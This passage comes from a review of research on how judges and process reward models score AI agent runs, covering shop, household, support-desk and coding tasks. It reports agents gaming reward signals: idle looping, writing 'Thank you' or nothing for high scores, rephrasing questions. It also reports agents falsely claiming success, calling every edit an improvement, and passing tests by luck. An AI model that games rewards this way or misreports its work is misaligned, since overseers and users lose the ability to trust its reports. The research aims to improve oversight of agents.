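| Sign out to get rid of personalized results | Yes | 0.60 → 0.02 |
| Select "4 stars and up" and get the message "Choose a category first" | No | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| Click on a toaster by mistake | No | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Enter a wrong password, which locks the account | No | 0.60 → 0.02 |

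The two judgements agree about the price filter and the locked account. Elsewhere, both can be right even though they seem to conflict, because they are answers to different questions.

Opening and closing the panel works every time and wastes only the steps it uses. A macro-judge makes a mistake here only if its score rises with each click. The version of Plan-MCTS without a macro-score got stuck in loops like this. AgentProcessBench has a separate neutral label for correct steps that achieve little.

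Signing out also works, but this shop then sends a new sign-in code to the user's phone, which the agent can't read. By carrying out a sound subplan, the agent has made the goal unreachable. If the page warned about the code, the macro-judge was wrong to still give a high score. Without a warning, a high score was reasonable on the evidence, even though the real chance of success had fallen sharply.

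The click on the star filter fails, but the agent can learn from the error message how to make the filter work. A program that abandons this branch because the click failed discards useful information. The click on the toaster is just a mistake, which the agent can undo by pressing the back button once.

A developer can check for mistakes by asking two judges the same question. If one answers that the filter is active and the other that it isn't, at least one is wrong.

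A falling macro-score doesn't always mean that the action did harm, either. Suppose an agent with a 0.60 chance of success opens a kettle's page to check the stock. Half the time the kettle is available and the chance rises to 0.80. The other half it is sold out and the chance falls to 0.40. The average afterwards is still 0.60, so the advantage of opening the page is zero, whatever the agent finds there. A judge that subtracts the earlier score from the later one would give the same action +0.20 or −0.20, depending on whether the kettle is in stock.

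Rewarding an agent for every step that works can teach it to waste time. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5-1.5B agent in the simulated household ALFWorld. In one version, they added a score for each action to the final reward. The score was 1 if the action was valid, had an effect and didn't just repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 otherwise. In another version, JEV, the TypeSafe AI model described earlier, saw the whole run and how it ended, and gave the probability that each step had made progress.

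After 60 rounds of training, the agent succeeded on 37.1% of tasks with the final reward alone, 11.4% with the rule and 72.1% with JEV's scores. These results, published in November 2026, come from one training run each, but the differences are large. Under the rule, the agent spent more of its steps looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects. These actions all have an effect but don't advance the task. With JEV's scores, they fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

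In one task from the same study, an agent had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. An agent trained without JEV's scores visited six places and then kept revisiting them until it reached the 50-step limit. The agent trained with the scores finished in nine steps.

### Ranking by value and ranking by advantage

Suppose one action leaves the chance of success at 0.9 and another raises it from 0.3 to 0.5. The first has an advantage of zero and the second an advantage of 0.2. The second action therefore ranks higher by advantage, even though the first ranks higher by value.

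The better ranking depends on how the program will use it. To finish this one task, the program should continue from the state with a 0.9 chance, but to train the agent, it should credit the action that raised the chance.

The two rankings can differ only when the actions start from different states. For actions from the same page, the program subtracts the same state value to get each advantage, so the order stays the same.

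Setlur and colleagues combine the two quantities in one score:

score = Q + α·A

Q is the action value, A is the advantage and α sets the weight of progress. With α at 1, the actions above score 0.9 and 0.7, and the second scores higher only if α is greater than 2. When the action values are closer, a smaller α can change the ranking. If one step lowers the chance from 0.65 to 0.60 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, the second scores higher once α exceeds 0.4.

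If the values were exact and the program could continue from only one state, 0.60 would still be the better choice. The bonus for progress helps when the program keeps several states, because it makes the program less likely to keep only states that come from the same promising page. On mathematics problems, Setlur and colleagues found that a search with the bonus was more likely to produce at least one correct solution than a search by value alone.

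Advantage depends on a fair comparison. In Fan, Zheng and colleagues' main method, a step's credit is its JEV score minus the average score of all steps in several attempts at the same task. This worked in the household but not in WebShop, the simulated online shop. An untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low, while almost any search looks like reasonable progress. Suppose three searches score 0.8 each and three purchases score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so every search gets +0.3 and even the best purchase gets −0.1. The agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it can't succeed without buying.

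The researchers solved this by comparing searches with searches and purchases with purchases. The purchases in the example average 0.2, so the best one now gets +0.2 and the searches get zero. With this change, JEV's scores raised the success rate in WebShop from 59.1% to 72.2%. The scores were the same under both methods, so the browsing came from the comparison, not the judge.

### Whose progress should count?

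Setlur and colleagues show that rewarding the agent in training for its own progress adds nothing, though that agent is the obvious choice for measuring progress. Training on final rewards already makes actions more or less likely according to the agent's own advantages, so rewarding those advantages again leads to the same update.

They therefore measure progress with a different model, the prover introduced earlier. In the formula above, Q then refers to the agent in training and A to the prover. A prover that almost always fails or almost always succeeds can't show which steps helped.

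One way to make a prover between these extremes is to let the agent try K times and keep the best attempt. If the agent succeeds from a state with probability Q and the selection is perfect, the prover's chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time after one step and 40% after another.

| Prover | After the weaker step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
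| One attempt | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Best of 32 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The difference is clearer with four attempts but hidden with 32. Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that an update's guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the agent's actions. The guaranteed improvement shrinks if the prover and the agent would rank those actions in opposite orders. A prover can therefore be useful even if it is weaker than the agent.

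The experiments, published in October 2024, used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In searches with the smallest model, the best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model was for itself. Training with rewards for progress produced models over 7% more accurate than training with rewards for correct answers alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

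A strong prover can also lead an agent into a useless loop. When the researchers rewarded each step by the prover's chance of success after it, rather than by how much the step raised that chance, the agent learned only to rephrase the question. Rephrasing earned a high reward because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

The same problem could affect a strong language model that judges a weak agent. If the judge assumes the agent will recover from any detour, it may give idle steps the same score as useful ones. But these experiments don't test that, and they involve no environment.

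### How the aggregation rule can create disagreement

To compare whole runs, a program has to combine each run's step scores. Suppose a judge scores the four steps of run A at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and all four steps of run B at 0.7.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Preferred run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.700 | A |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.700 | B |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.240 | B |
| Last score | 0.200 | 0.700 | B |

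Which run ranks higher can therefore depend on whether the step scores are combined by their mean or their minimum. The mean is a reasonable choice if the step that scored 0.2 was clicking on the toaster, because the agent can easily recover, but the minimum is better if that step locked the account.

The rule should also suit the kind of score. If each score estimates the chance of success, the last one already takes the earlier steps into account, so the program can use it alone, as Xi and colleagues do when they choose among finished runs. If each score shows only whether one step was correct, the last one doesn't reflect earlier mistakes.

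Some rules for combining step scores also depend on the number of steps. Multiplying the scores favours short runs. For example, twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36, less than the 0.49 for two steps that each score 0.7. Adding the scores or counting correct steps favours long runs.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue for using something close to the minimum step score in mathematics, where one wrong line spoils the solution. They criticize two common ways of training process reward models on final answers. Averaging gives every line the same credit, including the wrong one. Repeated continuations measure whether the model succeeds later, so a wrong line can score high if the model usually corrects it. The training data then in effect contains macro-judgements instead of the micro-judgements the researcher wanted.

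Their model predicts the probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by line t. The overall error score is a weighted average of these probabilities, with each line's weight proportional to e^(pₜ/α). When α is very small, the score is close to the highest probability of error, and when α is very large, it is close to an ordinary average. If we treat run A's scores as chances of being correct, its error probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With α at 1, as in the main experiments, A's overall error score is 0.38 and B's is 0.30, so B ranks higher. With an ordinary average, A's score would be 0.275 and A would rank higher.

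In tests published in June 2026, this method was slightly better at detecting first errors. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, it reached an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method trained on outcomes. Using only the highest probability of error worked badly, because the model learned to give meaningful scores only at the end of a solution.

The basic version of the argument assumes that a solution never recovers from an error. An agent's lowest-scoring step should therefore decide the verdict on a run only if the agent couldn't undo that step.

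### Sums and minimums in training

The rule for combining step scores can also change what a model learns. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Suppose the kettle agent reads three buying guides, scoring 0.5 for each, and then chooses the wrong kettle, scoring −1.

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
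| Read the first guide | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Read the second guide | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Read the third guide | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Choose the wrong kettle | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The sum encourages the agent to start with a guide and discourages it from choosing a kettle at all. The minimum gives all four steps the score of the worst one, so the agent gains nothing from adding pleasant but useless steps before a failure. Any steps after the worst one would get zero.

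*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve mathematics problems. The judge was a process reward model based on the same model. When the training used sums of the judge's step scores, it collapsed at training step 25. The judge gave higher scores to the thinking at the start of an answer than to the solution that followed, so the model learned to think without solving the problem. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

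With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version of the model averaged 49.3%. But around training step 270, the model started getting high scores another way, by writing something irrelevant, such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The judge scored each step without information about whether more would follow, so it had no basis for marking such a reply as a failure.

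Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average across the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The evidence that checked answers keep training stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve the final model.

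### Training a model to predict promise and progress

AgentPRM, the process reward model by Xi and colleagues, learns about value and advantage together. It predicts an action value for each step, and training minimizes

loss = value error + β·progress error

The value error is half the squared difference between the predicted and labelled action values. The progress error is the squared difference between the predicted and labelled changes in those values from one step to the next. β is set to 1.

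Suppose the correct values of two successive steps are 0.60 and 0.70. One model predicts 0.70 and 0.60, and another predicts 0.70 and 0.80. Both are wrong by 0.10 at each step, so their value errors are equal. But the first model predicts a fall of 0.10 instead of a rise of 0.10, which adds a progress error of 0.04 (the square of the 0.20 difference). The second predicts the change correctly, so its progress error is zero. Training on both value error and progress error therefore discourages mistakes that reverse the sign of an advantage.

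Xi and colleagues tested the method in November 2025 on about 100 tasks each from WebShop, BabyAI (moving objects in a grid) and TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes). The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B when the search kept eight states and tried eight actions from each. The BabyAI figures are average rewards, and the others are success rates.

| What the scoring model learned | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
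|---|---|---|---|
| Final results only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step values | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Step values and progress (AgentPRM) | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gain on WebShop is too large to be chance, but the one on BabyAI is tiny. The progress term may not account for all of the gain, because AgentPRM also got its labels differently, from temporal-difference estimates. A comparison model trained on labels from repeated continuations reached 70.5% on WebShop, but it needed 1.9 times as many tokens of training data. In a separate test, though, removing the progress term lowered performance both in searches and when choosing among finished runs.

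Progress affects what AgentPRM learns, but the trained model still gives each action a single estimated value, and the search ranks actions by that value. AgentPRM may therefore estimate changes in value more accurately and still score an idle step from a promising page higher than a helpful step from a poor one.

### A progress signal from post-training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get a progress signal without training a separate scoring model. Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The researchers compare the finished model with an earlier version, called the reference. Their score, the "progress advantage", is

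A(s,a) = β·log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the finished model assigns to action a in state s, and π_ref(a|s) is the reference's probability. The constant β reflects how strongly training discouraged the model from moving away from the reference. If reinforcement learning raised the probability of the price filter from 0.3 to 0.6, the logarithm is +0.69. If it lowered the probability of the advertisement from 0.3 to 0.1, the logarithm is −1.10.

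The researchers prove that this ratio equals the advantage if the finished model is the best possible solution to its training objective. Real models only approximate that solution, and outsiders usually can't check how closely. The objective also covers everything the developer rewarded, which may not match what this user wants.

Tests published in June 2026 used the score to choose among eight runs of each task. The table shows success rates averaged over four benchmarks: function calls, WebShop, general office-style tasks and airline customer service.

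| Method | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight runs | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| One run with no random choices | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| Chosen by ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Chosen by progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| At least one of the eight succeeded | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The gains over a single run came entirely from WebShop and the airline tasks. There was no difference on the function calls, and a single run with no random choices did better on the general tasks with both models.

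Another test measured how well the score predicted whether a customer-service run had succeeded. On 50 airline tasks, the score ranked runs better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, for three of the four agents. On 114 retail tasks, Sonnet did better for three of the four, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the score.

The best way to combine scores depended on the use here too. Each word fragment gets its own score, so the researchers had to combine the scores within each step and then across steps. Averaging within each step and then taking the lowest step score worked well for choosing a run, but taking the highest score within each step and then averaging across steps was better for predicting success. The researchers picked the best rule for each test, which favours their method, although they report that a single fixed rule also beat the other methods.

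How well the score works also depends on the reference model. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, researchers used the score to pick one run per puzzle. When the reference was the exact model from which training had started, they picked a successful run for all 64 test puzzles. When they used an earlier base model instead, they did only 4.1 points better than picking at random. Companies rarely publish the intermediate version from which training started, so a substitute is often the only option.

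Setlur and colleagues' objection to using an agent's own advantages doesn't apply here, because this method uses them to choose among runs, not to train the agent further. But the method scores an action on whether it was a good choice, regardless of its result. Pressing a broken Apply button gets the same score as pressing a working one, and only the scores of later steps can reflect the failure. A program that relies on the filter being active therefore still needs a separate check.

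### When stagnation looks like progress

All these methods assume that the run contains the information needed to judge progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when it doesn't. An agent had six attempts to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. After each edit, a gate accepted the change or restored the previous version. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site.

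This is what happened in one run where the gate simply trusted the agent's own report.

| Edit | Sign-ups before and after |
|---|---|
| Remove two steps before sign-up | 33 → 47 |
| Write a clearer headline and add a prominent button | 47 → 95 |
| Remove a verification step | 95 → 104 |
| Add text about other users above the button | 104 → 98 |
| Add an email field to the first page | 98 → 97 |
| Add a named customer's recommendation | 97 → 91 |

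The agent described all six edits as improvements, and the gate accepted them all. The last three look just as sensible as the first three, and the agent carried them out as intended.

In other runs, the gate was a separate judge model, stronger than the agent. It received the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, along with a warning in its prompt that decorative edits can reduce sign-ups. In a third set of runs, the gate used the simulator's results. Each version had three runs with 18 edits in total, 10 unhelpful and 8 helpful.

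| Gate | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Separate judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge was more critical than the agent but made mistakes in both directions. It could detect that an edit made the page longer, but could not determine how much a longer page would reduce sign-ups. When Park and Choi replaced the goal with five requirements that the judge could check in the files, it made no mistakes. The agent's own reports were still useless, because it called every edit an improvement.

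The perfect result for measured sign-ups follows from the design, since that gate accepted an edit only if sign-ups rose. The researchers also wrote the formula that determines which edits help, so the error rates apply only to this simulator. They don't name the models, and three runs per gate are very few. One of the judge's three rejections counted as wrong was arguably right, because the edit removed a verification step and would have let in more unverified users. The experiment still shows clearly that a better judge might not help when the record lacks evidence of progress, because the program has to get that evidence from somewhere else.

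*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four signs that an agent is stuck: it repeats an action and gets the same result, its recent actions are nearly identical, a measure of progress stays flat, or the judge's score stops rising. Checking for repetition would have caught the household agent that walked among the same six places, but not the website agent, whose edits were all different. The website agent's own verdicts were also all positive, so only the number of sign-ups showed that the site was getting worse.

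These checks can also stop an agent that is doing useful work. If the kettle agent has to read ten pages of results, it presses "Next" nine times while the number of completed subgoals stays the same. A limit of five steps without measurable progress would end the run halfway through the list.

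## What does a judge miss when it looks mainly at the result?

In the website experiment, the record contained no evidence of whether the edits helped. A judge can also miss a problem when the record does contain evidence of it. Developers often show a judge only the user's request and the agent's last message, which takes little compute but hides the steps. Even a judge that reads every step may give too much weight to a confident ending.

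Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle, and the shop requires its support agent to check that the order is eligible before refunding it. If the agent skips the check and the order happens to be eligible, the customer gets the same money and message as after a proper refund. A judge that looks mainly at the result can miss the skipped check, even though skipping it again could lead the agent to refund an ineligible order for the next customer.

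### One fault at a time

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tests judges on such cases at a simulated shop's support desk. A scripted agent handles each request correctly in six steps. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the money or escalates the case to a person, and replies. A second program then makes one change to this run and replays the actions, so every result in the faulty record still comes from the simulated shop. The shop's software allows a refund without an eligibility check, as a real payment system would.

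This gives exact labels without human annotators. The test set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. In August 2026, Qwen2.5-14B judged every run in two ways. The reply-only judge received the shop's written procedure, the request and the final reply, and was told not to treat the absence of visible steps as evidence of failure. The step-checking judge also received every step and had to compare each one with the procedure.

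| Fault | Reply-only judge, faults flagged | Paired discrimination | Step-checking judge, faults flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
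| Stops before refunding or escalating | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The first four faults do not change the reply, so the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its original and could not tell them apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, which would look like a partial success to a developer who measured only that rate.

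Paired discrimination corrects for this:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their originals flagged

For example, the reply-only judge flagged all 50 runs that stopped early, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 originals, so its paired discrimination was 50/50 − 17/50 = 0.66. When the agent looked up the order twice, the judge flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs and the same 17 originals, so its paired discrimination was zero. Han and colleagues used a similar subtraction for blocks of proposed actions.

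How often the judge flagged clean runs depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, and 10 of 16 cases in which the shop had already refunded the order, but none of the 50 other clean runs. Among the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the judge most often detected the two that can occur only where a refund is due, at rates of 74% and 76%. These rates make it look better at detecting faulty refunds than it was, because it also flagged most clean ones.

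Dividing the faults by whether they changed the outcome doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of faults that left the outcome correct. Subtracting the rates at which it flagged the originals leaves 39 and 5 percentage points, which come entirely from the two faults that change the reply. A judge that reads only the reply can't detect even a serious error like a wrong refund if the message states the right amount.

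The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs. When it detected a fault, it also identified the exact faulty step, except in the early stops, where the fault is a missing step. This would help a program decide what to repair. But 100 clean runs are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, and the 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. If 5% of runs are faulty and the true false-alarm rate is 3.6%, only about 55% of the runs this judge flags will contain a fault.

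### Seeing the steps without checking the reply

The step-checking judge was weakest at catching invented promises. In these runs, the agent followed the procedure but added one of four sentences to its reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The record showed no subscription, and the procedure allowed only claims that the observations supported. The judge flagged all eight runs that promised a 10-euro voucher, but only one of the 42 runs with the other three promises.

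The judge mentioned the reply in 39 of its 41 explanations for missed promises, so it had not simply overlooked the reply. In 11 of the 41, it mentioned the invented promise itself and accepted it. Because there were only four different sentences, the overall detection rate of 18% depends heavily on how often the voucher appeared.

The two judges had different instructions and different information, so Mohammadi separated the two factors in October 2026. Qwen2.5-14B judged both the runs and the originals missing from the first test, under all four combinations of instructions and information. The table gives the false-alarm rate on 141 clean runs, and the paired discrimination for faults that changed the reply and for faults that didn't.

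| What the judge saw | What it had to assess | False alarms | Reply unchanged | Reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | The reply | 22.7% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | The reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

A judge had to see the steps to detect any fault that left the reply unchanged. The −0.01 comes from one pair in which the judge gave different verdicts on identical text.

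The instruction also affected what the judge flagged. When the judge saw all the steps but was told to assess only the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that were for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests with an invented product code and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. A judge asked about the result can apparently notice serious breaches in the steps, but it is more likely to miss small ones.

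Neither instruction solved the problem of invented promises. Paired discrimination was 0.26 when the judge assessed the reply and 0.18 when it assessed each step, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer might do better with a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the record, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

### More votes, new software and a smaller model

Mohammadi also had the step-checking judge assess each run three times, with some randomness in its answers, and took the majority verdict. This took 30.2 seconds per run instead of 10.4 and brought no measurable gain. The majority verdict detected 84.3% of faults, compared with 85.7% for a single verdict. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those cases all three verdicts were wrong, and voting can't remove errors that repeated verdicts share.

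Flagging a run if any of the three verdicts was negative would have caught 36% of the invented promises and falsely flagged 2% of clean runs. Mohammadi chose this rule after seeing the votes, so it needs testing on new data.

An update to the serving software had a larger effect than voting. Between August and October, Mohammadi updated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, from version 0.30.11 to 0.33.3. The model's weights, the prompts and the temperature of 0 stayed the same. After the update, the step-checking judge gave the same verdict as before on 392 of the 400 runs, but the reply-only judge did so on only 289.

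On the faults that didn't change the reply, the reply-only judge's detection rates fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but its paired discrimination was zero both before and after the update. A developer who tracked only the detection rate would have concluded that the update had badly damaged the judge, when it had never been able to detect these faults. The step-checking judge was probably more stable because it had evidence for its verdicts, whereas the reply-only judge was guessing about a plausible message.

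The smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with the step-checking prompt, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. It detected 99% of faults, more than any other judge in the study, but its paired discrimination was −0.01. Its F1 score was still 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs were faulty.

Its answers were still somewhat informative. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, whereas always naming the same step would have been right in at most a third of the faulty runs. It could often locate the fault in a faulty run but couldn't tell when a run had none. Only one prompt was tested, so it is unclear whether the model's size or the prompt's wording caused this.

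### From planted faults to an agent's own mistakes

The experiment covers one simulated support desk and two small models that run on a single computer, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger judges or other tasks. But no judge model can detect a fault that doesn't appear in its input, unless it can look up more information itself.

The planted faults are also more isolated than real ones. Each run contains only one, and the rest of the script continues as if it hadn't occurred. For example, when the scripted agent refunded the wrong amount, its reply still gave the authorized amount.

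To see how different real mistakes are, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B act as the agent in 60 runs. Fixed rules and an outcome check found faults in 13 runs, all because the agent stopped early. In October, the same model judged these runs.

| Judge | Flagged among 13 faulty runs | Flagged among 47 others |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-only | 11 | 18 |
| Step-checking | 6 | 4 |

The step-checking judge caught fewer than half of these early stops, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted ones. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the problem. In the planted early stops, the agent always ended by saying it was still looking into the matter. The numbers are small, and some of the other 47 runs may also be faulty because the fixed rules can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises. But the step-checking judge's near-perfect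 results depended on the kind of fault.

### Good outcomes from bad procedure

Larger studies of ordinary runs show that good outcomes often hide faults. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined customer-service runs from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench. The benchmark mainly checks the final state of a database. The researchers call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes that check but breaks the procedure.

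In tests published in March 2026, GPT-5 judged the full conversations against six requirements. The agent had to follow company policy, describe the policy correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the user's wishes and answer direct questions. The table shows each agent's success rate under the benchmark's check alone and with all six requirements added.

| Agent | Retail | Retail, with requirements | Airline | Airline, with requirements |
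|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the agent, between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt. The requirements also changed the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral did better than Kimi by the ordinary measure but worse by the stricter one.

In one case, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the customer's profile, which listed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. In another case, the agent booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 PM instead of 11 PM.

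A check of the database, however careful, would have missed these errors, because the final state was right and much of what was wrong was in the agent's messages. Mohammadi's first four faults were almost the opposite, since the steps were wrong and the message looked right.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124 of them, so its positive findings were mostly right, at least in the airline tasks. But the researchers checked only problems GPT-5 had flagged, so the review doesn't show how many it missed, or whether it missed more in its own model's runs.

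Software agents can also reach a good result by a poor route. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,136 runs in which an agent's code passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, and classified 122 of them (10.7%) as "lucky passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the tests in 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

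Fixed rules produced these classifications, with no language model as judge. The rules compare a run with other successful runs on the same task and check whether the agent explored the code, changed it and tested it in a sensible order. About a third of lucky passes came from repeated trial and error, and another third were incomplete fixes that passed because the tests didn't cover everything. For the incomplete fixes, the result may be wrong, so better tests might help more than closer inspection of the steps.

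The 10.7% figure depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff. They counted a passing run as lucky if it scored below 47 out of 100, a threshold based on the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study. Still, the large differences between models suggest that the scores measure something real.

### Credit for work that never happened

An agent can also report success when the result is wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success". Among 1,730 failed customer-service runs from τ²-bench, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming it had completed the task. These runs are separate from corrupt successes, which pass the benchmark's check.

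False claims occurred in 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This suggests that a second source of information discourages false claims, but one set of tasks is not enough to establish this.

In tests published in June 2026, Advani measured how well five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could distinguish false successes from real ones. None reached an AUROC above 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The best result came from Sonnet when Advani removed the agent's final message. Giving Sonnet the full task specification, including requirements the agent never saw, didn't improve on this.

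According to Advani, the judges relied on confident language. They consistently rated runs ending in an admission of failure as more likely to have failed than runs ending in a false claim. An agent could therefore score better with such a judge by claiming success than by admitting that it couldn't help.

These results qualify the lesson from the support desk. Most of Advani's judges saw the agent's steps, and making them go through the conversation turn by turn in one version barely helped. Mohammadi's step-checking judge had only six steps to read and a short written procedure, which each of the first four faults clearly broke. In an ordinary conversation, the judge has to work out what should have happened before it can notice what is missing. The five judges are also older than the best models of late 2026. In Im's test, the newer GPT-5.6-Sol missed fewer wrongful changes than GPT-4.1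 mini, but when given the policy it also rejected most of the good runs.

A much simpler program did better than the judges. It learned from labelled runs which words and phrases tend to accompany false claims. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. It detects patterns in the text and doesn't check what the agent did, so an agent that learned to write differently might evade it.

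*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for positive scores that lacked evidence across a wider range of work, including web research, programming and desktop control. Qwen3.5-VL-Plus helped to score 4,096 runs, using the finished files, a marking guide and a summary of the steps. Fixed rules then picked out 182 positive scores with little evidence behind them, for example because the agent had written no file. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed these scores and rejected 143.

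| What the judge gave credit for | Cases |
|---|---|
| A run stuck repeating itself until it ran out of room | 86 |
| An answer that appeared only in the marking guide | 26 |
| Text that looked like a tool call but never ran | 20 |
| Incomplete or malformed output | 7 |
| A run that exceeded its time limit | 4 |

In one case, the agent had to write an author's cause of death to a file. It put the right answer inside text that resembled a command for writing a file. The judge gave full credit, although no command ran and no file existed. In another case, the agent reported that a table contained no unusual values, but the judge praised it for finding the two listed in the marking guide.

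Small models running on a single workstation produced 124 of the 143 unsupported scores, including all of the repetitive runs and imitation tool calls. The problem was therefore much rarer among stronger agents. But 143 is a minimum, because nobody reviewed most of the positive scores that the fixed rules let through. In a sample of 100 runs, the audit reduced the average gap between the judge's and human experts' scores from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale of 0 to 1. The audit can only lower scores, so it can't correct one that the judge set too low.

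### When an unusual route is a good one

Judging the steps more closely can introduce errors, because a task may have several valid procedures. The kettle agent can filter by price and then by rating, or the other way round. A judge that compares its steps with a single reference run may penalize a harmless change of order.

In Mohammadi's experiment, the fixed rules missed every run in which the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy. A stricter rule, which required the exact sequence of the scripted run, caught all 50 and flagged no clean runs. But on runs with Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the other rules had passed.

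Of those 27 runs, 25 escalated the case more than once and 17 escalated it without checking eligibility. A duplicate escalation wastes a colleague's time but may do no other harm. The missing check is harder to assess, because the written procedure requires it only before the agent moves money, and escalating a case doesn't move any. The strict rule looked perfect on the clean runs only because Mohammadi had copied it from the script they all followed.

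Sahoo and colleagues reduce this problem by combining at least five successful runs on each task into a map of acceptable routes. Even so, they concluded that 15 of their 122 lucky passes had used a valid alternative approach. Excluding these lowers the share of lucky passes from 10.7% to 9.4%. They also found efficient runs that had little in common with the others. Comparing steps alone would have given these runs lower scores.

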